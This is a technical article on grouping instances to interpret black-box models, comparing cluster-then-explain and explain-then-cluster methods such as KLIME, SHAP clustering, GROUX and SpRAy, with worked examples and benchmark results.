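# Cluster-then-explain and explain-then-cluster: grouping instances to interpret a model

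## From one explanation per prediction to one per group

Cluster-then-explain and explain-then-cluster are two explainable AI methods that use a few explanations to describe how a trained machine learning model behaves. Both sort instances (patients, loan applications, film reviews) into groups and give each group one explanation. In cluster-then-explain, the analyst groups instances by their inputs before explaining anything. In explain-then-cluster, the analyst first explains each prediction separately, then groups instances with similar explanations.

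The model being explained, here called the target model, is treated as a black box. An analyst can feed it an input and read the output, but its insides, perhaps a thousand decision trees or several million network weights, are too complex to interpret directly. The usual remedy is a local explanation, which describes how the model behaves at or near one instance, mostly by giving one number per feature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation for one patient lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

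This works for one patient. For a whole dataset, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *ExplainReduce* that one explanation per data point soon comes to hundreds or thousands, more than a user can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "budget" for the number of explanations a person is willing to look at. In their experiments with human subjects, the budget was six documents in one task and ten in another.

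A single global explanation is much quicker to read than one explanation per prediction, but it is often wrong. If the target model computes a complicated function, a description that is accurate everywhere may be as complicated as the function itself. A simple description has to average over differences, and the average can mislead. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a toy classifier that takes a patient's age and the fraction of relatives who have a disease. Age is the more important feature over all patients, but its importance differs between groups. It takes more than one explanation to convey these differences, and three are enough. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with little family history, and neither matters much for older patients.

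### Explaining one prediction: LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. Near one instance $x$ it replaces the target model $f$ with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate $f$. The program creates some thousands of altered versions of $x$, queries the target model on each, gives each a weight that shrinks with its distance from $x$, and fits a sparse linear regression to the weighted results. The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

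$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

Here $z$ runs over the altered instances, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a cap on the number of features with non-zero coefficients. They choose those features with the lasso (a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then refit by least squares. The formula above is for numerical features. For text and images, their surrogate works on the presence or absence of words and image patches.

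The sum in this objective measures infidelity. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the target model's outputs, including the incorrect ones. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, since a feature that matters near one instance may not matter overall.

How local the fit is depends on the settings. According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), LIME samples tabular data from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole feature space, whichever instance is being explained. Only the weights tie the fit to $x$. In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) found that LIME's default settings tend to show a feature's general effect, and that detecting an effect confined to one region often takes tuning. Users who don't already know where such effects are have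 little to guide that tuning.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from a different question: how to share one prediction among the features. It borrows the answer from cooperative game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. Adding feature $i$ changes that expectation by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the feature's marginal contribution. The size of the change depends on which features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the $M$ features could arrive:

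$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a simple example. A model returns a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everybody else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the expected output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning of the fever first raises the expected output from 20 to 40, and learning of the cough then raises it to 80. In the opposite order, the cough adds 20 and the fever adds 40. Each symptom's SHAP value is its average over the two orders, which is 30. The two values sum to 60, the difference between the patient's prediction and the expected output, as SHAP values always do.

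LIME and SHAP return different kinds of numbers. A LIME coefficient is a slope. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, which is the slope times the difference between the instance's feature value and the average. Two instances under the same linear rule can therefore have different SHAP values, even with opposite signs, which matters when grouping instances by their explanations.

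### Grouping with k-means

The most common method for forming the groups is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The resulting groups are compact, with a small total squared distance between points and their centres.

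Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, note two properties that matter when the groups are used for explanation. Different starting positions can produce different partitions of the same data. The groups are also always Voronoi cells, meaning that each contains all the points nearer to its own centre than to any other, with flat boundaries halfway between neighbouring centres.

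K-means needs only a list of vectors, one per instance. Clustering the feature values groups instances in input space, while clustering their LIME coefficients or SHAP values groups them in explanation space. Two instances may be close together in one space and far apart in the other.

### The task in formal terms

*Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the problem in a form that fits all the methods discussed here. The input is a dataset of $N$ instances $x_1,\dots,x_N$, a target model $f$ that can be queried, and a budget $K$, the largest number of explanations the user can examine. The output is $K$ explanations, an assignment of every instance to one of them, and a region of application for each explanation, which is the stated part of input space where it is meant to hold. If each explanation takes the form used in LIME, the $k$-th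 one is a linear surrogate $g_k(x)=\theta_k^\top x$.

The assignment fits in a matrix $O$ of zeros and ones, where $o_{ik}=1$ if instance $i$ belongs to group $k$. LIME's objective then extends to groups:

$$\min_{\Theta,\,O}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_{ik}\!\!\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N(x_i)}\!\!\omega(x_i,x')\bigl(f(x')-\theta_k^\top x'\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Omega(\theta_k),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} o_{ik}=1 .$$

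$\mathcal N(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of $x_i$, $\omega$ is LIME's distance weight, $\Theta$ collects the $K$ coefficient vectors, and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on complexity. The constraint assigns each instance to exactly one group. Each group has one regression, fitted to its members' pooled samples.

When $K=N$, each instance can have its own group. The outer sums then split into $N$ separate LIME problems, which give one explanation per prediction. When $K=1$, the matrix is a single column of ones, so every sample from every neighbourhood goes into one regression, which is a global surrogate. The useful values of $K$ lie between these extremes, usually near the lower end. Gao and colleagues used budgets of 4, 10 and 20, depending on the size of the dataset, and Seppäläinen and colleagues found that for many problems as few as five local models can replace the full set.

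The matrix $O$ has a row for each of the $N$ instances but none for a new patient, so the objective does not specify the region where each explanation applies. Gao and colleagues suggest that a user could guess which explanation applies to the new patient, say by taking that of the most similar known case. The user could also solve the objective again with the new instance included, but this requires querying $f$ on the instance whose output the user hoped to predict. They therefore also measure generalised fidelity, which is fidelity on unseen instances. They simulate a user who receives a test instance, picks the explanation that seems to apply, and uses it to predict the model's outputs on ten altered versions of that instance. A group explanation can fail this test because the surrogate is poor or because the user had no good way to tell which surrogate to pick.

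### Regimes and the switching function

Whether $K$ explanations can be faithful depends on the target model. The favourable case is a piecewise linear model, which divides input space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) points out that this class includes neural networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0,x)$.

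A regime is a set of inputs on which the target model follows one simple rule. In a piecewise linear model, the rule is the linear formula for a piece. A large network may have far more pieces than anyone would read, so a regime there is a set of inputs on which one formula approximates the model closely enough. Some authors would call a regime a decision region, but that term more often means the set of inputs that receive one class label. A regime need not be compact or connected.

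Amoukou and Brunel use a test model that makes this concrete, and it will serve as the running example under the name of the switching function. It has six independent features, each uniform on $[-1,1]$:

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0,\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0.\end{cases}$$

There are two regimes, one for each sign of $X_6$. The feature $X_6$ selects the formula without appearing in either, and $X_5$ does nothing. Consider three instances:

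| Instance | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | Rule in force | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | X1 + X2 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | X3 + X4 | −0.1 |
| c | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.9 | X1 + X2 | −1.7 |

Instances a and b are only 0.2 apart but fall under different rules, while c is about 2.6 away from a and shares a's rule. If the model approves an application whenever its output is positive, it refuses b and c for unrelated reasons. It approves a and refuses c using the same formula.

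At one extreme of the grouped objective, a single ordinary least-squares surrogate for the whole distribution is $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)$. It accounts for half the variance of $f$, but it gives all four features half strength everywhere, which is correct at no point in the input space. Using one surrogate per regime reduces the error to zero. At the other extreme, fitting a separate surrogate to each of a thousand instances would mostly repeat the same two formulas for instances well away from the boundary at $X_6=0$.

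Local explanations have trouble near the boundary. LIME's samples around instance a fall on both sides of it, so the regression blends the two rules. SHAP has a problem that persists even far from the boundary. Amoukou and Brunel prove that it gives weight to features the active formula never uses, because the average over feature orders includes cases in which $X_6$ is still unknown and either formula might apply. The SHAP values of $X_1$ to $X_6$ for instance a are 0.375, 0.15, −0.1, 0.075, 0 and 0.2. They add up to the output of 0.7, as they should, but $X_3$ and $X_4$ receive nonzero values even though changing either would not change the prediction.

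### Three procedures and their names

The grouped objective has two unknowns, the assignment and the explanations, and each would be easy to find if the other were given. The three procedures differ in how they handle this dependence.

Cluster-then-explain first clusters the instances in input space, then fits one surrogate to each cluster. It assumes that the same rule applies to instances with similar features.

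Explain-then-cluster computes an explanation for every instance, clusters the explanations, and summarises each cluster, typically by averaging its members' explanations. The assumption is that similar explanations indicate a common rule.

Joint learning finds the groups and their explanations together, using each to revise the other. Gao and colleagues' GIME is one such method.

The names cluster-then-explain (CTE) and explain-then-cluster (ETC) come from the GIME paper, in which Gao and colleagues built a simpler method for each order to compare with GIME. Both practices are older than the names. Hall and co-workers at the software company H2O proposed a cluster-then-explain method called KLIME in 2017. As Hu and colleagues describe it, KLIME partitions the inputs, typically with k-means, and fits a local model in each cluster. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*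 (2020) adds that KLIME uses a global surrogate for a new instance that belongs to no cluster. Explain-then-cluster goes back at least as far. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) clustered participants in an Alzheimer's study by their SHAP values. They called this "supervised clustering" and credited the idea to a 2016 paper of their own. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) still uses the term.

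## Cluster-then-explain: grouping instances by their inputs

The grouped objective has two unknowns. Cluster-then-explain settles the assignment first, using only the inputs, which leaves $K$ separate regressions to fit. The standard implementation is KLIME, part of H2O's commercial modelling software, Driverless AI. *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017) describes its steps. Other versions follow the same steps but differ in how they carry them out.

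### The procedure

K-means adds up squared differences over all the features, so the clusters depend on the units. With income in dollars and age in years, they would depend almost entirely on income. Analysts therefore usually divide each feature by its standard deviation, which gives all features equal weight. However, they choose equal weights without knowing which features the target model relies on.

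The next choice is how to measure distance between instances. Hu and colleagues tried three measures in their own version of KLIME. The first was Euclidean distance on standardised features, and the second was Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for correlations between features. For the third, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the features with uncorrelated combinations, and kept enough of these to cover 95% of the variation. The target model was always a gradient boosting machine, an ensemble of many small decision trees. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogates reproduce on test data.

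| Dataset | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | After PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, 6 features | 0.679 | 0.666 | 0.621 |
| Personal loans, 24 features | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.587 |
| Mortgages, 7 features | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.962 |

$R^2$ varies by at most 0.06 between distances but by almost 0.4 between datasets. All three distances work about equally well on the mortgage data, which suggests that the model is close to linear there and that almost any partition would work.

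The analyst then has to choose $K$. KLIME runs a grid search and keeps the $K$ for which the surrogates' predictions best match the target model's, as measured by $R^2$. KLIME uses the target model only to choose among partitions that k-means has already made. DLIME (Zafar and Khan, 2019), a variant built for medical diagnosis, chooses $K$ without the target model. It uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with every instance as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The analyst stops before the merge that would bridge the largest gap. This gave two clusters on all three of the paper's medical datasets.

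For each cluster, KLIME fits a linear surrogate to the real training instances and the target model's predictions for them. If a cluster has fewer than 20 members, KLIME instead uses a single surrogate fitted to the whole dataset. The version that Gao and colleagues built as a baseline pools LIME's altered copies of the instances, as in the grouped objective.

The coefficients describe the group, and multiplying them by one member's feature values gives an explanation for that member. In an example from Hall and colleagues, a model predicts whether credit card customers will default. For one customer, the cluster's surrogate starts from a baseline of 0.418 and adds 0.251 because the latest payment is two months late. Smaller amounts for other late payments bring the total to 0.817. The target model predicts 0.740, which Hall and colleagues considered close enough to accept the explanation.

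A new instance goes to the cluster with the nearest centre and receives that cluster's surrogate. Gao and colleagues also tried two other rules, which match an instance to the explanation whose important features are most active in it. For their cluster-then-explain baseline, the nearest-centre rule gave the highest fidelity on validation data. DLIME instead finds the most similar training instance and uses that instance's cluster.

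### What the procedure assumes

Write $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ for the centres. The region of application of the $k$-th explanation is then the Voronoi cell

$$V_k=\{x : \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert\le\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert \text{ for all } j\}.$$

The explanations are faithful if every cell has a coefficient vector $\theta_k$ such that, up to an additive constant, $f(x)\approx\theta_k^\top x$ throughout the cell. This means that instances near each other in input space must fall under the same regime, and the regimes must be compact cells.

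With enough cells, almost any smooth model would satisfy the assumption, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. But $K$ is small, which makes the assumption demanding. If a regime consists of two separate pieces, such as very low and very high values of some feature, two of the user's $K$ explanations will describe the same rule.

Cluster-then-explain works well when the data have natural groups and the model follows a different rule in each. Suppose a hospital trains a model on newborns and adults. The two groups differ in weight, heart rate and most other measurements, so any sensible clustering will separate them, and the model may well have learned a rule for each. Now suppose instead that the model's rule changes at a threshold in one of thirty laboratory values. Patients just above and just below the threshold are alike in the other twenty-nine, so k-means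 is unlikely to separate them.

Data may also have no natural groups. In the simulation by Hu and colleagues, the six features are independent and normally distributed, so the instances form one round cloud. The true formula has a linear effect of the first feature, a bend in the second, a curve in the third and an interaction among the rest. With eight clusters, the surrogates had similar coefficients for the first feature, whose effect is the same everywhere. Hu and colleagues found no clear interpretation for the other coefficients and concluded that clustering such data is not meaningful. A partition guided by the target model reached an $R^2$ of 0.831 with eight groups.

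### K-means on the switching function

The switching function shows that regimes of the right shape are not enough. Its two regimes are the halves of a cube on either side of $X_6=0$. Both are compact and convex, and they are exactly the cells k-means would produce from centres at $X_6=-0.5$ and $X_6=0.5$ with every other coordinate at zero. The arithmetic that follows is an original calculation from the function's definition, not a published result.

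K-means with $K=2$ looks for the partition with the lowest within-cluster variance, meaning the average squared distance from an instance to its centre. A feature that is uniform on $[-1,1]$ has variance $1/3$, so the six together have variance 2 before any split. Cutting one feature at zero leaves each group with an interval half as long, on which the variance is $1/12$. The other five features keep their $1/3$ each. The total is

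$$5\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac1{12}=1.75.$$

This holds whichever feature is cut, because all six have the same distribution. Oblique cuts do worse. For example, a diagonal cut through two features leaves 1.78. K-means therefore has six equally good solutions, and which one it returns depends on the starting positions and random variation in the sample.

The surrogates fitted after each cut differ greatly in quality. The function has variance $2/3$, and the next table shows how much of that variance each pair of least-squares surrogates explains.

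| Feature cut at zero | Variance within clusters | Coefficients in the two groups | Share of variance of f explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| X6 | 1.75 | 1 on X1 and X2 in one group, 1 on X3 and X4 in the other | 100% |
| X1, X2, X3 or X4 | 1.75 | 0.5 on each of X1 to X4, and 0.375 on X6 with opposite signs in the two groups | 57% |
| X5 | 1.75 | 0.5 on each of X1 to X4 in both groups | 50% |

After a split on the irrelevant feature $X_5$, each group contains equal shares of the two regimes. Both regressions therefore return the single global surrogate, $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)$, and the user gets the same explanation twice. This surrogate predicts −0.75 for instance c from the earlier table, but the model outputs −1.7.

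A cut on $X_1$ does slightly better, but for a misleading reason. Among instances with positive $X_1$, the formula $X_1+X_2$ gives higher outputs on average than $X_3+X_4$. This difference appears in the regression as a negative effect of $X_6$, which is in neither formula.

Amoukou and Brunel analyse the same case and conclude that the k-means boundary depends on $X_6$ alone. They start from the centres of the true regimes, however, and so arrive at the one solution out of six that matches them. Their experiment is less favourable to input clustering than their derivation. When they trained a decision tree to reproduce the input-space clusters, it did not split first on $X_6$ and gave priority to features that were unimportant. (Clustering the instances by feature importance instead gave a tree that did split first on $X_6$.)

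Rescaling a feature breaks the tie. If $X_6$ is recorded in smaller units, so that it runs from −2 to 2, cutting it lowers the variance by 1, while cutting any other feature lowers it by 0.25. K-means will then find the regimes. If $X_5$ is rescaled instead, k-means will cut $X_5$ just as reliably. Standardising the data restores the tie, and Mahalanobis distance does not break it either, since the features are uncorrelated and equally spread.

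Clustering the inputs, however carefully, cannot reveal which case applies. A second model could be identical to the switching function except that $X_5$ determines the formula and $X_6$ has no effect. Because the inputs are the same, k-means returns the same partition for both models, and a partition that is perfect for one is useless for the other.

A surrogate $R^2$ of 0.5 is a clear sign afterwards that something is wrong, but it doesn't show where the boundary should be. The analyst could rerun k-means from many starting positions and keep the partition whose surrogates fit best, which on this function would eventually find the cut on $X_6$. That uses the model's outputs to choose the groups, which is a step towards joint learning. Halving all six features would guarantee a cut on $X_6$ without looking at the model, but it takes 64 cells for a function with two rules.

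### Bringing the model into the distance

Some versions still cluster before explaining but let the target model influence which instances count as similar. H2O's documentation, in *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments*, describes a filter in KLIME. The software trains a random forest to imitate the target model, ranks the features by their importance in that forest, and clusters on at most the top quarter of them. This keeps irrelevant features like $X_5$ from shaping the groups. In the switching function, however, $X_1$ to $X_4$ do affect the output, so they could still compete with $X_6$ in shaping the groups. The software skips the filter anyway when a dataset has six features or fewer.

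*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* (2020) changes the space in which k-means runs. The target model is a neural network that predicts whether first-line support staff at Volvo IT Belgium will pass an incident on to specialists unnecessarily. The method represents each incident by the activations of the network's last hidden layer, so incidents are close together if the network processes them similarly. It then fits a small decision tree to each cluster, using the original features to predict the network's scores. The search for $K$ ended at 27 clusters. In the one cluster reported in detail, the tree reached an $R^2$ of 0.908 and gave the example incident a score of 0.267, compared with the network's 0.290.

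Defining clusters by hidden activations addresses the objection that the clusters don't depend on the model, but it requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a black box. Most people also won't read 27 trees, and the resulting regions have no simple description in terms of the inputs. The fit in one cluster is weak evidence about the fit in the other 26.

### Advantages of clustering first

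The most obvious advantage is that it takes less computation. LIME in its default Python version queries the target model on 5,000 altered copies of every instance, which comes to 50 million queries for 10,000 instances. KLIME needs only one prediction per instance and a few regressions. It also doesn't need a working copy of the model. According to *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments*, a user can interpret an outside model by uploading a dataset with a column of its predictions.

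Each regression also uses many real instances, which makes the result more stable than a fit to random perturbations. Zafar and Khan tested this on data about breast cancer, liver disease and hepatitis. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network, picked one test patient at random, and explained the same prediction ten times. They compared the lists of selected features by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. LIME's average distance ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 and was highest for the neural networks. DLIME's average distance was always 0, as expected, because the procedure has no random step.

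A repeatable explanation can still be wrong, and Zafar and Khan did not measure fidelity. They acknowledge that accuracy may suffer when the dataset is small. Their hepatitis data left 64 patients for training, split between two clusters.

The groups are also easy to describe, because they consist of instances with similar features. A doctor can look at the average member of a cluster and recognise a type of patient. Letrache and Ramdani rely on this in their clustered partial explanation framework, which explains a random forest's predictions of breast cancer survival separately for each cluster of patients. They report that the importance of features varied between clusters in ways the global analysis did not show. The exact boundary of a k-means cluster is harder to communicate than its average member, because the boundary is an inequality involving every feature. Hu and colleagues note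 that people in business are more used to rectangular segments, such as customers over 40 with a balance below some amount.

Where regimes and natural groups roughly match, these advantages come with little loss of fidelity. On the three tabular datasets that Gao and colleagues used, their cluster-then-explain baseline did much better than explain-then-cluster, though worse than joint learning.

### GROUX and cluster-then-predict models

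The same sequence can also produce a predictive model without a black box. A cluster-then-predict model groups the instances and fits a simple model to the true outcomes in each group. Its results still show whether the assumption holds that one simple rule works within each group formed from inputs.

The largest comparison is *Benchmarking Cluster-Then-Predict Models to Challenge Prevailing Global Machine Learning Models* (Hambauer, Stoecker and colleagues, 2025), which tested six cluster-then-predict models, with linear models inside the clusters, against five global models on 20 datasets. The k-means version ranked fourth of the eleven. Versions that form the clusters with decision trees came fifth and were much simpler to interpret. Fourth place is respectable for a set of linear models and suggests that input clustering often works better on real datasets than on the switching function,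 though the ranking doesn't show how large the differences were.

Engineers have used the approach for other reasons. *Adjustment of Cluster-Then-Predict Framework for Multiport Scatterer Load Prediction* (2026) uses it to predict electrical loads, where a single model becomes less accurate as the number of loads grows. The method trains a separate regressor for each load in each cluster.

GROUX, introduced by Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) in *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, is a more elaborate method that tries to form clusters suited to linear models. It first approximates each feature's values with a series of straight segments and encodes each value as the slope and intercept of its segment, on the theory that instances with similar encodings belong under similar linear models. It then clusters the encoded instances while keeping the mix of class labels in each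 cluster close to that of the whole dataset. Otherwise a cluster may contain only one class, which leaves a classifier nothing to learn. Finally, it fits a logistic regression to the original features in each cluster and assigns each new instance to the cluster with the nearest centre.

On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, one run produced three groups. In the youngest group, which had an average age of 36 and the most education, education had an importance of 0.471 and age 0.313. In the oldest group, which had an average age of 45, the importance of education was only 0.018. A single global model would have obscured this difference.

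Setzu and colleagues tested GROUX on about a dozen tabular datasets in two ways, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The first test scored each regression within its own group. GROUX's regressions averaged 0.841 and those from plain k-means 0.703, even after k-means clusters with a single class were excluded. In the second test, GROUX and k-means classified instances by assigning each one to the nearest centre. With the best settings for each dataset, GROUX scored 0.738 and k-means 0.668. One logistic regression for the whole dataset scored 0.676, so dividing the data with k-means gained nothing. A single decision tree scored 0.723, and GROUX's lead over it is small compared with the variation between datasets. Averaged over all settings, GROUX scored 0.616, below every alternative in the comparison.

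The drop from 0.841 to 0.738 probably occurs because GROUX uses the class labels to balance its groups. A new instance has no label, so the nearest centre may not belong to the group whose rule fits. The encoding did not improve accuracy. Averaged over the other settings, GROUX scored 0.839 within groups with it and 0.843 without it, although the encoded version needed about 20 groups instead of 24. Balancing the labels and allowing more groups helped most. Raising the initial number of clusters per class from 3 to 50 increased the within-group score from 0.790 to 0.895, but it also increased the average number of regressions to read from 3 to 58.

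## Explain-then-cluster: grouping instances by the model's reasons

In explain-then-cluster, the analyst clusters explanations instead of inputs, so the groups depend on the model. Clustering the inputs gives the same groups for every model applied to the same data, whether the model switches formulas on $X_5$ or on $X_6$.

### From explanations to groups

The first step is to compute an explanation vector $e(x_i)$ for every instance. Its entries can be LIME coefficients, SHAP values or, for an image, one score per pixel. A classifier with several classes has a separate SHAP value for each feature and class. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* concatenates these values, so a patient with 39 features and three possible diagnoses becomes a vector of 117 numbers. To explain only predictions on data not used in training, the paper splits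 the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, explains its predictions for the part left out, and averages the results over repeated splits. This reduces the influence of noise that a model has fitted, but the averages then describe a series of retrained models instead of one target model.

The analyst then chooses a distance between explanations, usually Euclidean. SHAP values don't need to be standardised, because they are all in the units of the model's output. Standardising them would give a feature with almost no effect as much weight as the most important one.

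Any clustering algorithm can form the groups. Common choices are k-means, hierarchical clustering, and HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of points and can leave scattered points ungrouped.

Finally, the analyst summarises each group, most simply by averaging its members' vectors. An average of LIME coefficients is a set of slopes, so with an intercept it can serve as the group's linear surrogate. An average of SHAP values describes how much each feature contributed to the members' predictions, but it doesn't give a formula for predicting new instances.

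The first step takes the most computation, and the amount varies greatly. For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a way to compute exact SHAP values that takes 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features, or about 13 minutes for 10,000 predictions. Methods that treat the model as a black box are much slower. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that using them to explain a kidney disease dataset of 10,745 hospital visits would take almost two days of processor time.

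### The assumption about explanations

The switching function is an ideal case for this procedure. If each explanation is the exact slope of the function at that instance, then instances a and c, which both follow $X_1+X_2$, get the vector $(1,1,0,0,0,0)$, and instance b gets $(0,0,1,1,0,0)$. Although a is much closer to b than to c in input space, in explanation space it is at a distance of 2 from b and 0 from c. Every other instance also gets one of these two vectors, so any reasonable clustering into two groups recovers the regimes exactly.

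Explain-then-cluster generally assumes that explanations are similar for instances within a regime and different across regimes. The computed explanations must also be accurate enough that their errors don't hide the differences between regimes.

Unlike cluster-then-explain, explain-then-cluster assumes nothing about the shape of a regime. If a regime consists of separate pieces, they can share a group, and the user reads their rule once. However, the groups depend on how accurate the explanations are. Because LIME blends the two formulas near the boundary, instance a may end up in either group or in a spurious third one.

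### Common units and ignored features

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues argued for clustering SHAP values, which they call supervised clustering. SHAP values all have the same units, so the features don't need to be scaled, and a change in a feature affects the groups only if it affects the prediction. In the switching function, $X_5$ has a SHAP value of 0 for every instance, so it cannot influence the clustering.

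Lundberg and colleagues used 2,000 people from a census dataset and a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They applied hierarchical clustering to the SHAP values, which grouped people with similar reasons for their predicted income. To measure clustering quality, they predicted the model's output for each person from the average output of that person's group, and tracked $R^2$ as the groups merged from one per person into a single group. In both this dataset and one on Alzheimer's disease, $R^2$ stayed higher with SHAP values than with Saabas's older attribution method for trees, which considers only one order of the features.

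This is weaker evidence than it seems. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so for $M$ features

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\sqrt{M}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert .$$

Instances with nearly equal SHAP vectors must therefore have nearly equal outputs, even if they follow different rules. The test also did not include a clustering of the inputs.

*Explainable AI for Trees* compares the explanations with the inputs more directly, though only visually. A model predicted which patients with chronic kidney disease would progress to kidney failure within four years. Principal component analysis of the SHAP values revealed two main kinds of risk factor, one associated with creatinine in the blood and the other with protein in the urine. Doctors measure both because they give complementary information. The same analysis of the 333 original features did not show this structure.

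### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Clustering explanations has been most useful for finding models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to look for this behaviour in image classifiers without anyone having to inspect thousands of explanations.

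SpRAy first computes a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output and works back through the network, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a score. These scores add up to the output. SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, which makes the clustering faster and statistically easier.

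The clustering step treats the heatmaps as a network of points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common version. Heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ have similarity

$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

if one is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. With $S$ for the matrix of similarities and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the algorithm computes the eigenvectors of $L=I-D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each heatmap a few new coordinates, on which k-means or a similar method can form the clusters.

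The eigenvalues also help to choose the number of clusters. If the network consists of $k$ separate pieces, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. If the pieces are almost separate, $k$ eigenvalues are small and the next is clearly larger. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for this jump, called the eigengap. Delzer and Bender suggest that spectral clustering's advantage over running k-means directly on the heatmaps is that it can find non-convex groups.

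Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for horse images revealed four strategies. In one, the classifier detected a horse and rider, and in another it relied on hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two relied on a source tag, a line of copyright text near the edge of the photograph, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag.

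Test accuracy did not reveal this, because the classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network that relied on the horses themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the explanation by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the clusters alone because they test the supposed rule on the model itself.

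The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make photographs square. In aeroplane photographs this padding was usually plain blue, because it repeated the sky at the edge. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand, and found it only through the clusters.

Other researchers have since built on the method. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) draws a two-dimensional map of the images for visual inspection, using the new coordinates from spectral clustering instead of the heatmaps. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and summarises each cluster by its mean heatmap.

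SpRAy is less reliable when few images lack the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used it to label images by whether they contained a shortcut, so that other methods could correct the model. In most of their datasets, the smallest group, in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong class, had 8 of the 800 training images. They found that SpRAy performed poorly with such imbalance and with complex features. This is a serious limitation because many correction methods depend most on the labels for those few images.

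### Recovering hidden subclasses

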